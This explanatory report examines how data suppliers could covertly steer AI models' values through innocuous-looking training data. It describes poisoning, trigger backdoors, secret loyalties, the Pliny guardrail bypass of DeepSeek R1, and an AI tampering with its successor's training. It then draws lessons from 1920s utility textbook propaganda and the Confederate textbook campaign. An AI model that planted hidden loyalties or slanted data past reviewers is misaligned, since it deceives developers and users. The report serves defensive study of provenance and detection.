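# Covert steering of AI models' values through innocuous-looking training data from suppliers

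## How supplied training data reaches a model, and how it could steer it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour mostly from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect some of those examples from the public web and buy, license or generate the rest. Training on them gives a model dispositions, which are stable tendencies in how it answers or acts, such as favouring a country, a person or a cause. Value steering means changing those dispositions on purpose, and it is covert when those responsible tell neither the developer nor the users. A data supplier is any outside party whose text, ratings, tasks or model outputs a developer uses for training, and every supplier has at least some opportunity to steer. Nobody has publicly shown a commercial supplier doing so, and the evidence that it could work comes mostly from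 experiments.

In one ordinary purchase, Mercor, a San Francisco company that sells training data to AI developers, had several hundred people write questions a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and then a detailed list of what made it ideal. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 on people who train AI for a living, follows one of these workers, who goes by Katya. Each task took her hours, and other people then reviewed the results. Her managers called the buyer only "the client", and nobody told her whose model she was training or for what purpose.

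Nothing in that account suggests tampering, but a tampered set might contain ten thousand such pairs about holiday plans, phone contracts and recent history, all with correct and polite answers. Across the whole set, though, one country's companies would come up first a little too often, and its government would get the benefit of the doubt where other governments would not. A reviewer who read the pairs one at a time would find no errors. The lean exists only in the set as a whole, and detecting it requires a comparison with clean data, meaning similar examples that nobody made or selected to steer a model. (Examples made or selected for that purpose are altered data, which research papers usually call "poisoned".) Alternatively, the answers may come from another AI model with leanings of its own, and the buyer may not know that a model was involved.

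### The stages of training

How much a supplier's dataset can steer a model depends on which stage of training uses it. The first stage is pretraining. The model, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the model learns language and general knowledge. One supplier's text is normally a tiny part of the total.

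Fine-tuning applies much the same procedure to a smaller, chosen dataset, often question-and-answer pairs like Katya's. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, or a general assistant into a specialist. These datasets are small enough for a single order to matter. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the data trade from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes a training team that considers 10,000 to 100,000 good records enough to bring a model to a fairly high standard in some specialist fields.

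Training on human ratings works less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers from the model and pick the best. The developer typically trains a second model on those choices so that it can score new answers automatically, then adjusts the first model towards answers that score well. Much of the newer trade is in practice tasks, each with an assignment, a simulated workplace with its own email and calendar, and a program that grades the attempt. Where no single answer is right, experts break quality down into a rubric, a marking scheme that can run to forty or fifty conditions and sometimes more than a hundred. A bias in the rubric could reach the model even if the rubric's author wrote no answers, because training strengthens whatever the rubric rewards. The answers carrying that bias would come from the developer's own model.

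Finally, a developer can train one model, the student, on text generated by another, the teacher. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, transfers the abilities of several specialist teachers to one student. The student copies habits along with abilities, and it can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect researchers call subliminal learning.

### The supply chain in 2026

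Katya reached Mercor through a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles and an interview with an AI system. Mercor says around 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its older rival Scale AI claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to figures reproduced by the research blog beSpacific. Mercor also says its contractors together earn more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

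These sums come from few buyers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) cites American press reports of a financial document that puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70 percent from a year earlier. About 91 percent came from developers of general-purpose models, and Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor also wants Chinese developers as clients and plans to open an Asian office in 2027, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

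Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 虎嗅网 that laboratories and suppliers design some datasets together for a single buyer, while others go to several buyers by agreement. If a shared dataset were altered, it could tilt rival models in the same direction, and comparing those models would then be less likely to reveal the problem.

The Chinese market for training data followed the American one by six months to a year. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba bought more data from outside suppliers in 2026, and DeepSeek now has staff dedicated to buying data. A single record of how somebody used an app can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a full record of a workplace task about 10,000 yuan. Some suppliers look for the mail and chat archives of bankrupt companies and use them to recreate a working office where models can practise. Developers also create variations of the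 records they buy, which may turn 100,000 records into 300,000. This would presumably multiply any slant in the originals, and it makes the provenance of each example (who made it, how and for whom) harder to trace.

Expert firms attract most of the press coverage, but they are one group of suppliers among several.

| Supplier | What it provides | Where it usually enters | Who else can shape the data |
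|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling and expert-contractor firms | Answers, ratings, rubrics | Fine-tuning and training on ratings | Recruiters, workers, reviewers, the workers' AI tools |
| Licensed publishers | Articles and archives | Mostly pretraining | Journalists, editors, owners |
| Public datasets and the open web | Web pages, code, test questions | Mostly pretraining | Anyone who can publish |
| Makers of synthetic data and practice tasks | Model outputs, simulated workplaces | Fine-tuning and later practice | Whoever trained the teacher model |
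| Customers of fine-tuning services | Their own datasets | Fine-tuning of a private copy | The customer's own suppliers |

The Associated Press agreed to license part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and News Corp agreed to a similar deal in 2024. Published text has a named author and public readers, so a quiet change is harder to hide there than in a private set of chatbot answers. Public datasets lack this protection, and even widely used ones may not be read closely. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems for testing models, and a check of 138 of its problems found material faults in 59.4 percent. These were honest mistakes in a dataset that specialists across the field had worked with, and changes designed to avoid notice would presumably be harder to find.

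### Who wrote the data, and who has seen it

Workers in this chain often do not know who the client is, and the client may not know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, CrowdGen, Prolific and similar platforms, where people who cannot register buy access from people who can. A platform may therefore vet an account holder carefully and still not know who is using the account. Outlier also does not reveal its clients, although documents point to Google and Meta.

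Workers may also be passing on a chatbot's work. The best figures come from platforms that academic researchers use for surveys. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers recruited 2,500 workers on Prolific and directly asked a randomly chosen group whether they had ever used AI on a submission; 11.3 percent of that group admitted they had. A few workers accounted for most of the use. Even where the instructions explicitly prohibited AI, buyers approved and paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions on which they had made a payment decision. AI use also varies widely by platform. In surveys with 250 participants altogether, Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found AI-assisted answers in under 10 percent of cases on Prolific and over 80 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of 100 researchers surveyed for *Can Crowdsourcing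 Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen AI-written responses. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers missed some.

None of these studies measured the expert firms that supply the big developers. The rate there could be lower, because those firms pay far better and Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software. But 虎嗅网 repeats trade talk of suppliers who sell synthetic data under an expert's endorsement. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, a funding notice and a weak source, reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries. Some of that money may pay for interviews like Katya's, but the figure still suggests that AI models do much of the work inside a company that sells human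 expertise. If a chatbot helps produce the data and nobody records it, the buyer may be training on the output of a teacher model it doesn't know about, which matters if the buyer is worried about steering.

In March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP broke into the chain by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code stole login credentials from companies that used the library. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of firms affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A second gang, Lapsus$, then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training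 secrets at risk* (2026). Meta had not resumed the work by late July. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists at least seven class actions.

These accounts all concern theft, and none mentions altered data. Theft is still relevant to steering because stolen credentials sometimes allow an intruder to change files as well as copy them, and because details of how developers train models and what data they order are useful to anyone who wants to write data that will pass inspection. Employees who change jobs can also take such details with them. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale AI sued Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former executive took more than 100 confidential documents with him, including strategies about a large customer.

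Customers of fine-tuning services supply their own training data, and the service trains a private copy of a model on it. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said that it ran customers' data through its moderation tool and a GPT-4-based filter to find unsafe examples. Such checks target content that breaks safety rules. Ten thousand polite answers that favor one airline break no such rules, and the service has no obvious reason to object, because the customer may want that preference. This becomes a problem when the customer bought the dataset from someone else and does not know that it favors the airline.

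### Five questions about any attempt

Attempts at covert steering differ in who acts, by which route, what disposition that actor wants the model to have, whether the disposition shows always or only under a trigger, and how many people it reaches.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, gives the fullest account of who might attempt it. Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of actor. They put states first, because states have the motive, the money and a record of comparable operations, although discovery would harm them diplomatically. They rate insiders at AI companies, including executives, as moderately likely to act, along with terrorist groups, whose limited skills would confine them to crude changes in public data. The fourth kind is an AI system that has developed unwanted goals and tampers with its successor's training. Banerjee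 and Aarne leave out financially motivated groups because they consider the payoff too small for the effort. Their argument is persuasive for the example they give, in which someone biases a model's views on certain shares and trades ahead of the effect. It is less persuasive for a manufacturer that only wants chatbots to recommend its products a little more often, since that requires no timing or trading account.

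Banerjee and Aarne distinguish pretraining data from the data that developers use afterwards. An outsider can get text into pretraining data by publishing it on the web. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, and users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. But someone using this method, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Anyone who can get data into the later stages can steer the model much more precisely.

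The disposition may be as broad as sympathy for a government or as narrow as a habit of recommending one bank. It may show in every relevant answer, or only when the input contains a particular feature, called a trigger. A trigger can be a secret phrase or something that occurs naturally in the context, such as signs that the model is working on American government software.

How many people a biased dataset affects depends on which model is trained on it and how the dataset is used later. If a company fine-tunes a private copy of a model for its own staff, the bias affects that staff. A general model affects everyone who consults it, and if other models are trained on its outputs, it may affect their users too. The size of a bias is therefore a poor guide to its importance. A bias too slight to notice in any one conversation could matter in a model that millions of people ask for advice,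 while an obvious one in an internal help desk might affect only a few dozen people before someone fixes it.

### What covert steering is not

Every developer chooses values for its models, and many publish them. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Users who dislike the published values can argue against them or switch to another developer's models. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that public scrutiny and market pressure have some chance of dealing with open loyalties, while hidden loyalties are designed to escape both.

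Bias can also arise unintentionally. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. From the outside, the behaviour looked just like a planted loyalty to Musk.

Sabotage of ability aims instead to make a model less capable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to catch it fairly easily, because developers constantly measure performance. Values have no comparable score that everyone wants to increase.

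The Grok case shows how hard these distinctions are to apply. A model's lean towards a country might come from the developer's policy, unintended patterns in web text or a supplier trying to steer the model. These cases differ in intention and disclosure, but the model's answers could be identical in all three. Tests on the model can establish that a lean exists, but an investigator needs to know where the training data came from to trace the lean to its source.

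### From open bias to secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne rank the ways of planting a behaviour in a model by sophistication. The lowest level is systematic ideological bias, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party. The next is basic backdoors, in which a trigger sets off a fixed kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The highest is sophisticated secret loyalties, in which the model works for somebody's interests across many situations, without a trigger, and plans how to do so unnoticed. They do not think current models have the awareness and independence this requires, but expect that to change in the near future.

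Kwon and colleagues use the term more widely. They call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The definition does not require planning. A chatbot that reliably speaks slightly too favourably of one company would seem to qualify if somebody had secretly arranged it. A hidden bias towards a doctrine would not qualify if no person or organisation behind it benefited, though it would still count as value steering. Kwon and colleagues report that openly available models already contain proof-of-concept loyalties that tests of a model's answers miss, so at least the modest versions are not hypothetical.

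Banerjee and Aarne consider broad bias the least worrying of their three kinds because it shows consistently, without needing a trigger, so evaluators can detect it by repeatedly asking the model about political subjects. They see the lack of staff and procurement rules as the main gap.

This seems right for a strong lean on a famous controversy, but it is less convincing for the kind of steering a supplier might want. Evaluators find biases on the topics they ask about, and few would think to ask a model about two makers of irrigation pumps, as they all would about Taiwan. A slight lean may also fall within the ordinary differences between models. Banerjee and Aarne concede that people disagree about what counts as neutral, and that a developer who has found a bias may struggle to trace it to particular examples or remove it without making the model worse. Their ranking is therefore about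 how easily a bias can be discovered, which helps only if someone is looking for it. They accept that a biased model in wide use could do considerable harm.

### Does a supplier need an insider?

The data that developers use after pretraining comes mostly from private sources, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that attackers can alter it only with insider access. In a footnote, they make an exception for partly public data, such as the thumbs-up ratings from users that some developers train on, which outsiders could abuse.

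The claim holds for datasets already on a developer's servers. It does not fit a supplier, who has no need to break in because the developer is buying the data. Banerjee and Aarne come close to saying so when they advise developers to give outside data, such as Scale AI's, "heightened scrutiny", but their four actors do not include suppliers. They mention a compromised supply chain only as one way a state might gain access.

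Insiders still have some advantages over ordinary suppliers, who learn little after sending off their files. Insiders can study the filters that screen incoming data and write examples to get past them. They also know what else goes into the training run and can examine the trained model before its release.

How much a supplier knows about a laboratory's plans for its data depends on their relationship. Suppliers that design datasets jointly with a laboratory know a good deal about its purposes. Mercor sells evaluation as well as training data, so it may write both the data a model learns from and some of the tests the model is judged by. It has also hired researchers from OpenAI, as any company in its position would. Suppliers also learn something from which batches a laboratory accepts or rejects. Chinese developers have started to run ablations, in which they train with and without a purchased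 dataset and compare the two models, and they drop suppliers whose data proves to be poor. Ablations would be a good way to detect a shift in a model's values if anyone measured for it. But developers reportedly run them to check whether the data was worth the money, so a dataset that improved a model's legal work while tilting its politics would pass.

How much someone could steer a model also depends on their position within the supplier. Katya wrote a small fraction of one dataset, while software monitored her screen and reviewers checked her work. If she had slanted her answers, the effect on the finished model would probably have been slight. A manager who writes the instructions and rubric for several hundred workers like her can slant all their answers at once. The workers don't know who the client is or what the work is for, so they would have little reason to find the instructions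 strange.

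## The electric utilities' campaign in American schoolbooks, 1920s

Schools, like AI developers, get much of their teaching material from outside suppliers. In the 1920s American power companies used this to turn pupils and students against public ownership of utilities, partly with their own books and partly by changing other people's. Historians know a good deal about how they did it because a federal inquiry later obtained the industry's internal letters and accounts and publicly questioned its publicity managers.

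### The quarrel over ownership

Electricity, gas, telephone and streetcar services were usually local monopolies, and Americans disagreed about who should own them. Supporters of public ownership argued that a private monopoly could overcharge every household and would have good reason to bribe the officials meant to control it. Opponents expected city-run plants to hire politicians' friends and relatives, keep prices too low to pay for new equipment, and lose their best managers to private firms. According to Nye, in *Public Relations as Covert Political Communication*, either case could appeal to most Americans, so people argued mainly from examples of towns where power had turned out cheap or expensive. This gave an advantage to anyone who could choose the examples.

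The National Electric Light Association (NELA) was the trade body of the private power companies. It represented more than 500 of the largest, which produced over 90 percent of the country's electricity, according to figures from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway cited in DeSmog (2023). Nye puts NELA's publicity budget at just over $500,000 in 1923 and more than $1 million in 1928. Local utilities spent over $25 million on public relations and advertising in 1927. None of these amounts shows how much was spent on the work in schools, and the $25 million includes ordinary advertising.

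The historian Daniel Robert has written the fullest account of the schools campaign. His *Courteous Capitalism* (2016) shows that managers were frank with each other about its purpose. Bernard Mullaney, who ran the industry's publicity committee in Illinois, wanted to "fix the truth about the utilities in the young person's mind" before other ideas took hold. Mullaney's counterpart in Nebraska told an investigator that he took an interest in schoolchildren because they were the next voters.

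### Finding the unwelcome passages

The industry worked through state committees such as the Illinois Committee on Public Utility Information. Managers first surveyed textbooks on economics, civics and government, noting passages they disliked and which schools used the books. In Illinois, the telephone company paid a young college instructor to spend several months on this survey in 1924. Managers then pressed school boards, principals and parent-teacher associations to drop the books they objected to. The Iowa committee approached boards in fifteen towns, and its director said that nearly all moved the books to the library shelves for reference. Robert counts seven or eight schools that refused, mostly in places that already had a publicly owned power plant.

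The boards knew who was complaining, and the utilities paid for the work themselves. Pupils, though, simply received a different book.

People in the industry disagreed about how much harm the passages did. NELA's director, Merlin Aylesworth, considered some of them very harmful, though he thought they probably affected teachers more than pupils. Staff at AT&T's headquarters read the Illinois extracts and found little to worry them. One department advised that trying to change the books was more likely to turn the public against the company than the books were.

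### Rewriting a best-seller

In April 1925 representatives of the electricity, gas and telephone industries met in Louisville, Kentucky, to decide how to deal with publishers. Fred Jenkins, NELA's representative, wanted to confront them in person. The representatives agreed to ask for revisions and to threaten publishers with the combined opposition of the utility industries if they refused.

A few days later, at an athletic club in Chicago, Jenkins ran into an acquaintance from Ginn & Company, publisher of the country's best-selling civics textbook, *Community Life and Civic Problems*. The book had sold at least 100,000 copies a year since 1922. Its author, Howard Copeland Hill, headed the social sciences department at the University of Chicago's Laboratory School. Jenkins asked, without naming the book, what a business should do about inaccurate textbooks, and the acquaintance told him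 to go to the publisher.

AT&T's representative, J.L. Spellman, called the plan "full of dynamite" and feared that authors would accuse the companies of trying to control what schools taught. AT&T left the committee before its May meeting with Ginn but continued to approach publishers separately. Ginn's executives promised to show Jenkins future editions. Jenkins told a colleague in Missouri to keep this secret because it might embarrass the publishers. By 1928 Hill was sending drafts to Jenkins and Mullaney, who edited them and suggested additions.

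In 1922, Hill wrote that utility companies had "at times bribed city officials, broken the laws, misled public opinion" through their hold on newspaper advertising. He also described "watered" stock, which companies issued beyond the real value of their property. *Vocational Civics* (1928), which Robert treats as the same book under a new title, left out both subjects, although Hill mentioned one questionable campaign contribution. The new book told pupils that government regulated private utilities in every state but one. It asked them to define a natural monopoly and say who owned the local ones, but no longer asked for three arguments on each side of public ownership.

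The 1922 text is more balanced than Robert suggests when he presents this as a friendly book replacing a critical one. He quotes its statement that rates were lower and politics purer under government ownership as if it were Hill's own view, but Hill attributed it to supporters of government ownership and then gave their opponents' reply that such ownership was wasteful and corrupting. The 1922 edition also mentioned that nearly all states had regulatory commissions, and it already contained the question about natural monopolies. On these points the revision kept what suited the companies and removed what did not. The change of title suggests that the book's scope changed too, which may explain some of the cuts. A reader could have checked the new book for false statements, found none, and still not noticed what had been removed.

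This was the best hidden of the industry's methods and probably among the cheapest, since the utilities only did some editing and made a threat. Hill appeared to be the only author, Ginn published the book, and schools bought it in the ordinary way.

### Free booklets

The committees also wrote their own teaching material and gave it away. Robert quotes distribution figures from the later testimony:

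| Area | Year | Recorded distribution |
|---|---|---|
| New England | 1926 | Samples to 900 schools, of which 289 asked for more; 62,000 copies in all |
| Texas | 1927 | 80,000 booklets to 350 high schools |
| Illinois | 1927 | More than 65,000 pamphlets |
| Iowa | 1927 | Over 20,000 copies in bi-weekly mailings |
| Kansas | Not given | 13,000 copies of one booklet |

The Connecticut committee said that its *Public Utility Catechism* reached 76 percent of the state's high-school students. The figure for Missouri is 97 percent of all enrolled students, or 88,453 pupils. The Missouri figure presumably covers high schools only, because the state had more than three million inhabitants.

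Most teachers needed little persuading, because they were overworked and often poorly trained, and the booklets came free with lesson plans. In Iowa, the committee kept a list of teachers who had not ordered any, and a local manager visited them to ask why.

The state committees, which the utility companies funded jointly, paid for most of this. They did not always hide their authorship. The Online Books Page's *More about Illinois Committee on Public Utility Information* lists several of the booklets under the committee's own name, though a teacher might have taken a "committee on public utility information" for a public body. The Kansas committee copied the Illinois booklet and printed endorsements in it from Kansas's teachers' association and superintendent of instruction.

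Some of the content was wrong. The Connecticut catechism cited a business research body, the Industrial Conference Board, for a claim about the cost of living in towns with public power plants that the board had never made. More often, the booklets left things out. The director of the New England committee testified that it had "purposely kept out" municipal ownership. The committee also avoided government regulation, because many public plants in the region were regulated and pupils might conclude that those plants were legitimate. In Texas, which had few public plants, the booklets praised regulation as fair because it made private monopolies look respectable. This pattern is much easier to see by comparing the two regions' booklets than by reading only one region's.

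### Paying the experts

The companies paid academics to present the companies' views under a university's name. In Missouri the committee's secretary, John Sheridan, drafted material for John McCaustland, a dean of engineering, who received $75 a lecture to speak at the state's three teachers' colleges. A power company's lawyer read the draft first and objected that it mentioned "the people" so often that it sounded like propaganda. Sheridan edited it and sent it to McCaustland as only a suggestion. The future teachers in the audience therefore could not see the utilities' part in the lectures, and 10,000 printed copies went to summer-school students who had not attended.

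The utilities' Colorado committee wanted a sympathetic researcher at the state university. It had a prominent educator propose a fellowship without mentioning the utilities, then offered to help when the university took up the idea. The university hired Herbert Wolfe and the companies paid half his salary, although the committee's chairman admitted Wolfe gave most of his time to utility affairs. When Colorado's high-school debating league debated whether the government should build Boulder Dam, Wolfe told managers they could send pupils to the university for arguments against it.

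Much larger sums went to the top of the profession. Clyde Ruggles, an economist and dean at Ohio State, led a NELA committee that looked for hostile passages in college textbooks and urged professors to change their reading lists. He helped arrange a NELA gift of $90,000 over three years to Harvard, which hired him two years later. Harvard paid him $15,000 a year, less than half what he earned from the utilities as a consultant. The companies also paid professors' expenses at conferences that Ruggles organised. The professors knew who was paying, but the companies asked their own executives to stay away so that the events would look academic.

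Nye describes a pamphlet, sent in 1926 to every member of Congress and many universities, that did not name its sponsor. The National Electric Light Association had sponsored the research, paid the printer and mailed the copies. The pamphlet, by E.A. Stewart of the University of Minnesota, concluded that farmers in Ontario paid no less for electricity from their public system than Americans paid private companies. Ontario's farmers in fact paid about 40 percent of what American farmers did.

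Time reported in 1929 that utilities were accused of bribing teachers, but the payments Robert documents went to academics. The only efforts he records to influence schoolteachers were free books, visits from managers, and supportive articles and advertisements in their professional magazines.

### How the campaign came out

On 15 February 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, to investigate the power and gas industries. Most of the resolution dealt with the finances of holding companies, but another clause covered efforts to influence public opinion about public ownership. The hearings began in March. By the end of June 1929, the commission had questioned 148 witnesses and collected 8,118 typed pages of testimony and 4,489 exhibits (Federal Trade Commission, 1929).

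The Commission made no charges, and its power to demand documents had limits. Electric Bond & Share, one of the largest holding companies, refused to hand over its expense ledgers. Preparing the case over that refusal kept the Commission's lawyers so busy that they held no hearings on propaganda from mid-October 1928 until nearly mid-January. In July 1929 a federal judge ruled that witnesses had to answer relevant questions, but that the Commission had not yet justified its demand for the books.

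Few people would have read the full record, but the journalist Ernest Gruening condensed its first three years into *The public pays* (1931), a book of under 300 pages. Gruening, Nye and Robert all draw heavily on the same hearings, so their agreement about what the companies did is not independent confirmation. The evidence is still strong, because much of it is the managers' own letters and admissions.

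There is less evidence that anyone had discovered the campaign from the books themselves. The dean of engineering at the University of Kansas came closest. When the committee asked him to endorse its booklet, he replied that it was one-sided and its claims "extravagant", but the committee distributed it anyway. Robert also credits the novelist Upton Sinclair with picking up part of the story in *The Goslings* (1924), an attack on business influence in American schools, so at least one outsider was suspicious before the hearings. But the dean was judging an openly promotional booklet that the committee had sent him, and Sinclair was already looking for corporate interference. Robert names no teacher or reviewer who worked out from Hill's revised text that utility managers had edited it, though there was little time to do so because the book appeared in the year the hearings began.

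Some people did not object to a book even after learning who had paid for it. Utilities had given $15,000 towards *The Story of Public Utilities*, a book for schoolchildren in Rochester, New York. After this became public, the city's school superintendent still said that the book contained no propaganda. According to Robert, many people used that word only for falsehoods, so they would not apply it to a book of true statements.

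### The educators' committee and the political cost

In November 1928 the National Education Association, the main national organisation of teachers and school officials, appointed a committee of ten to look into the matter. Its chairman was Edwin Broome, who ran Philadelphia's public schools. Time's *Indoctrination of Youth* quotes him as saying the members unanimously believed that schools should teach children "how to think, not what to think", and should not use material meant to advertise or bring profit to any agency in the community. Under the second principle, a school could reject a booklet because of who stood to gain from it, without having to show that it was inaccurate.

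The committee presented its report at the association's 1929 convention in Atlanta. Of the 37 states that replied to its survey, four had laws against propaganda or outside materials in schools, and only five of 33 school boards had rules on corporate material. More than 80 percent of superintendents said they frequently received requests to endorse commercial or propaganda material. Committee members were particularly concerned that children, unlike adults reading advertisements, could not choose to avoid such material. Many teachers disagreed. One was glad to give pupils useful facts whoever published them, while another thought it too hard to decide which materials to allow and preferred to allow none.

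Accounts differ on how much the exposure hurt the industry. History News Network's *Indoctrination in Schools?*, which summarises Oreskes and Conway's work, says that the campaign "backfired spectacularly" and made NELA a symbol of capitalism out of control. Senator George Norris, a leading advocate of public power, used the findings to accuse the companies of deceiving the American people. The utilities closed most of their information committees, and in 1933 the Edison Electric Institute replaced NELA. Two years later Congress put the holding companies under strict federal regulation, though by then the Depression and several major bankruptcies had given it other reasons to do so.

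Robert, however, finds that most of the public was indifferent and that AT&T's reputation barely suffered. Most of the power industry remained privately owned. The scandal also did not stop other industries from trying to influence schoolbooks. In the 1940s the National Association of Manufacturers reviewed more than 500 textbooks for signs of socialism, and its warnings led schools to remove thousands of books.

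### What pupils learned

The record proves that the effort was large and organised and that schools accepted the material, but it contains almost nothing on whether pupils changed their minds. An order for 80,000 booklets doesn't show that anyone read them. AT&T's Illinois company counted 3.2 million pupils at its school film shows between 1926 and 1935, but that figure measures attendance and must include many children more than once. The director of the Rocky Mountain committee rejoiced that students' heads were no longer "crammed" with public-ownership theory, but his job was to produce that result.

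Nobody compared pupils who had used the booklets with similar pupils who had not, as economists later did for a textbook reform in China. Later politics cannot show whether the lessons changed pupils' views either. A fifteen-year-old who read a utility booklet in 1927 reached voting age in 1933, the year Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority, then the country's largest public power project. The lessons may have failed, or they may have had a small effect that the Depression outweighed. Robert believes executives trusted polite service from their clerks more than publicity to win over the public.

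### What carries over to data suppliers

The campaign is therefore poor evidence that slanted material changes minds, but much better evidence of how it gets past reviewers. Busy teachers accepted lessons that saved them work, and a developer short of good examples has a similar reason not to ask many questions. Hill's name was trusted, so nobody had reason to check the book for the power companies' influence, just as a buyer may see no need to recheck a well-known dataset after an update. Leaving facts out worked in every region because reviewers looked for errors rather than omissions. Provenance rules for training data address the same weakness, since a record of who had written and paid for what finally exposed the utilities.

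The schoolbook campaign differs from AI training in other ways. Teachers presented the booklets and could dispute them in class, and pupils heard other opinions at home. Training adjusts a model directly on each example, although the rest of its data may push it the other way. But a developer can run an ablation to see how a supplier's data affected a model, which a school board could not do with its pupils.

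Hill's old and new books were on public sale, so anyone who suspected something could have compared them, whereas few outsiders ever see a commercial training set. The utilities also needed hundreds of managers across dozens of states, who wrote to each other constantly and kept the letters. A manager at a data company who slants the instructions for a few hundred contractors might not need to write to anyone else about it, and investigators would have far less to find.

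## The Confederate heritage campaign to decide which textbooks were acceptable

Unlike the power companies, which hid their part in rewriting schoolbooks, groups devoted to the memory of the Confederacy worked openly, above all the United Daughters of the Confederacy. They published a list of statements for Southern schools to reject in history books and pressed officials to apply it. Authors and publishers then did much of the rewriting themselves.

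The dispute was about the Civil War of 1861 to 1865, in which eleven Southern states tried to leave the United States and lost. The great majority of historians hold that slavery caused the war. Many white Southerners preferred an account, known as the Lost Cause, in which the states had a constitutional right to leave, the North was to blame for the war, and enslaved people had been content and well treated. This account also helped justify Southern laws segregating Black citizens.

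### From complaints to commissions

Confederate veterans formed a national association in 1889, and the United Daughters of the Confederacy followed in 1894. Both soon had committees reviewing schoolbooks across the South, according to Civil War Memory's *Long-Legged Yankee Lies* (2009), which introduces historian James McPherson's essay of the same name. Cox argues in *Dixie's Daughters* that elite women did more than the men to lead the wider movement.

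At first the groups complained about one book at a time. In 1901 a veterans' committee in Texas objected that a children's history by D.H. Montgomery praised Abraham Lincoln. It wanted the state to drop the book unless Montgomery gave Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, as many pages as Lincoln. *Lost Cause Textbooks* (King, 2018), an undergraduate thesis based partly on the veterans' own magazine, also quotes a more ambitious proposal from 1902. Anna Benning, who chaired the Georgia Daughters' textbook committee, wanted state money to go only to schools that used state-approved books. She said all the schools would then ask for such books and get them, because "the manufacturer must cater to the market".

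Nearly all the Southern states set up commissions to choose textbooks for every public school, while most Northern states left the choice to local school systems. North Carolina had one by 1906, so the Daughters could lobby a single body instead of lobbying school systems town by town, as they had before. The governor assured them he would appoint only people who shared their view of the war, according to Facing South's *Twisted Sources* (2019), a detailed and openly hostile history of the campaign. By 1916 the Daughters were reviewing history books and sending their verdicts to the commission.

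### The Measuring Rod

In 1919 Mildred Lewis Rutherford, a Georgia writer and former historian general of the Daughters, turned these complaints into a test that anyone could apply. Her 23-page pamphlet, *A Measuring Rod to Test Text Books, and Reference Books*, told reviewers to reject a book if it:

- described the Constitution as anything but a compact between sovereign states;
- did not explain the principles the South fought for and the violations of its rights that led it to secede;
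- called Confederate soldiers traitors or rebels, or the war a rebellion;
- said that the South fought to keep its slaves;
- described slaveholders as cruel or unjust;
- glorified Lincoln and vilified Davis without a truthful reason from before 1865;
- left out the South's heroes while giving prominence to the North's.

Rutherford also warned against rejecting a book for poor reasons, such as that it left out the reviewer's grandfather. These concessions make the test look moderate, but the fourth rule excluded what most historians now consider the main cause of the war. The last rule seems to require only balance, and reviewers could apply it by counting. *The Mint Julep Consensus* (Bohan, Bradshaw and Morris, 2020) reports that some campaigners counted lines to check that Davis appeared as often as Lincoln.

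A joint committee of the heritage groups asked everyone who chose books for schools and colleges to reject any that failed the test. It asked Southern librarians to write "Unjust to the South" on the title page of any failing book they held, and librarians and educators elsewhere in the country to do the same. Rutherford expected school boards' committees, heads of private schools and their teachers to do the testing. They did not need to know about the war, because they only had to recognise forbidden statements.

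Bohan and colleagues write that the veterans officially adopted the rejection rules, but the pamphlet contradicts this. The veterans' committee approved Rutherford's outline, but she added the rules herself, and they were the part of the document that reviewers could most easily use. According to a footnote to the rules, there had been no time to show them to the veterans, but Rutherford thought they would approve.

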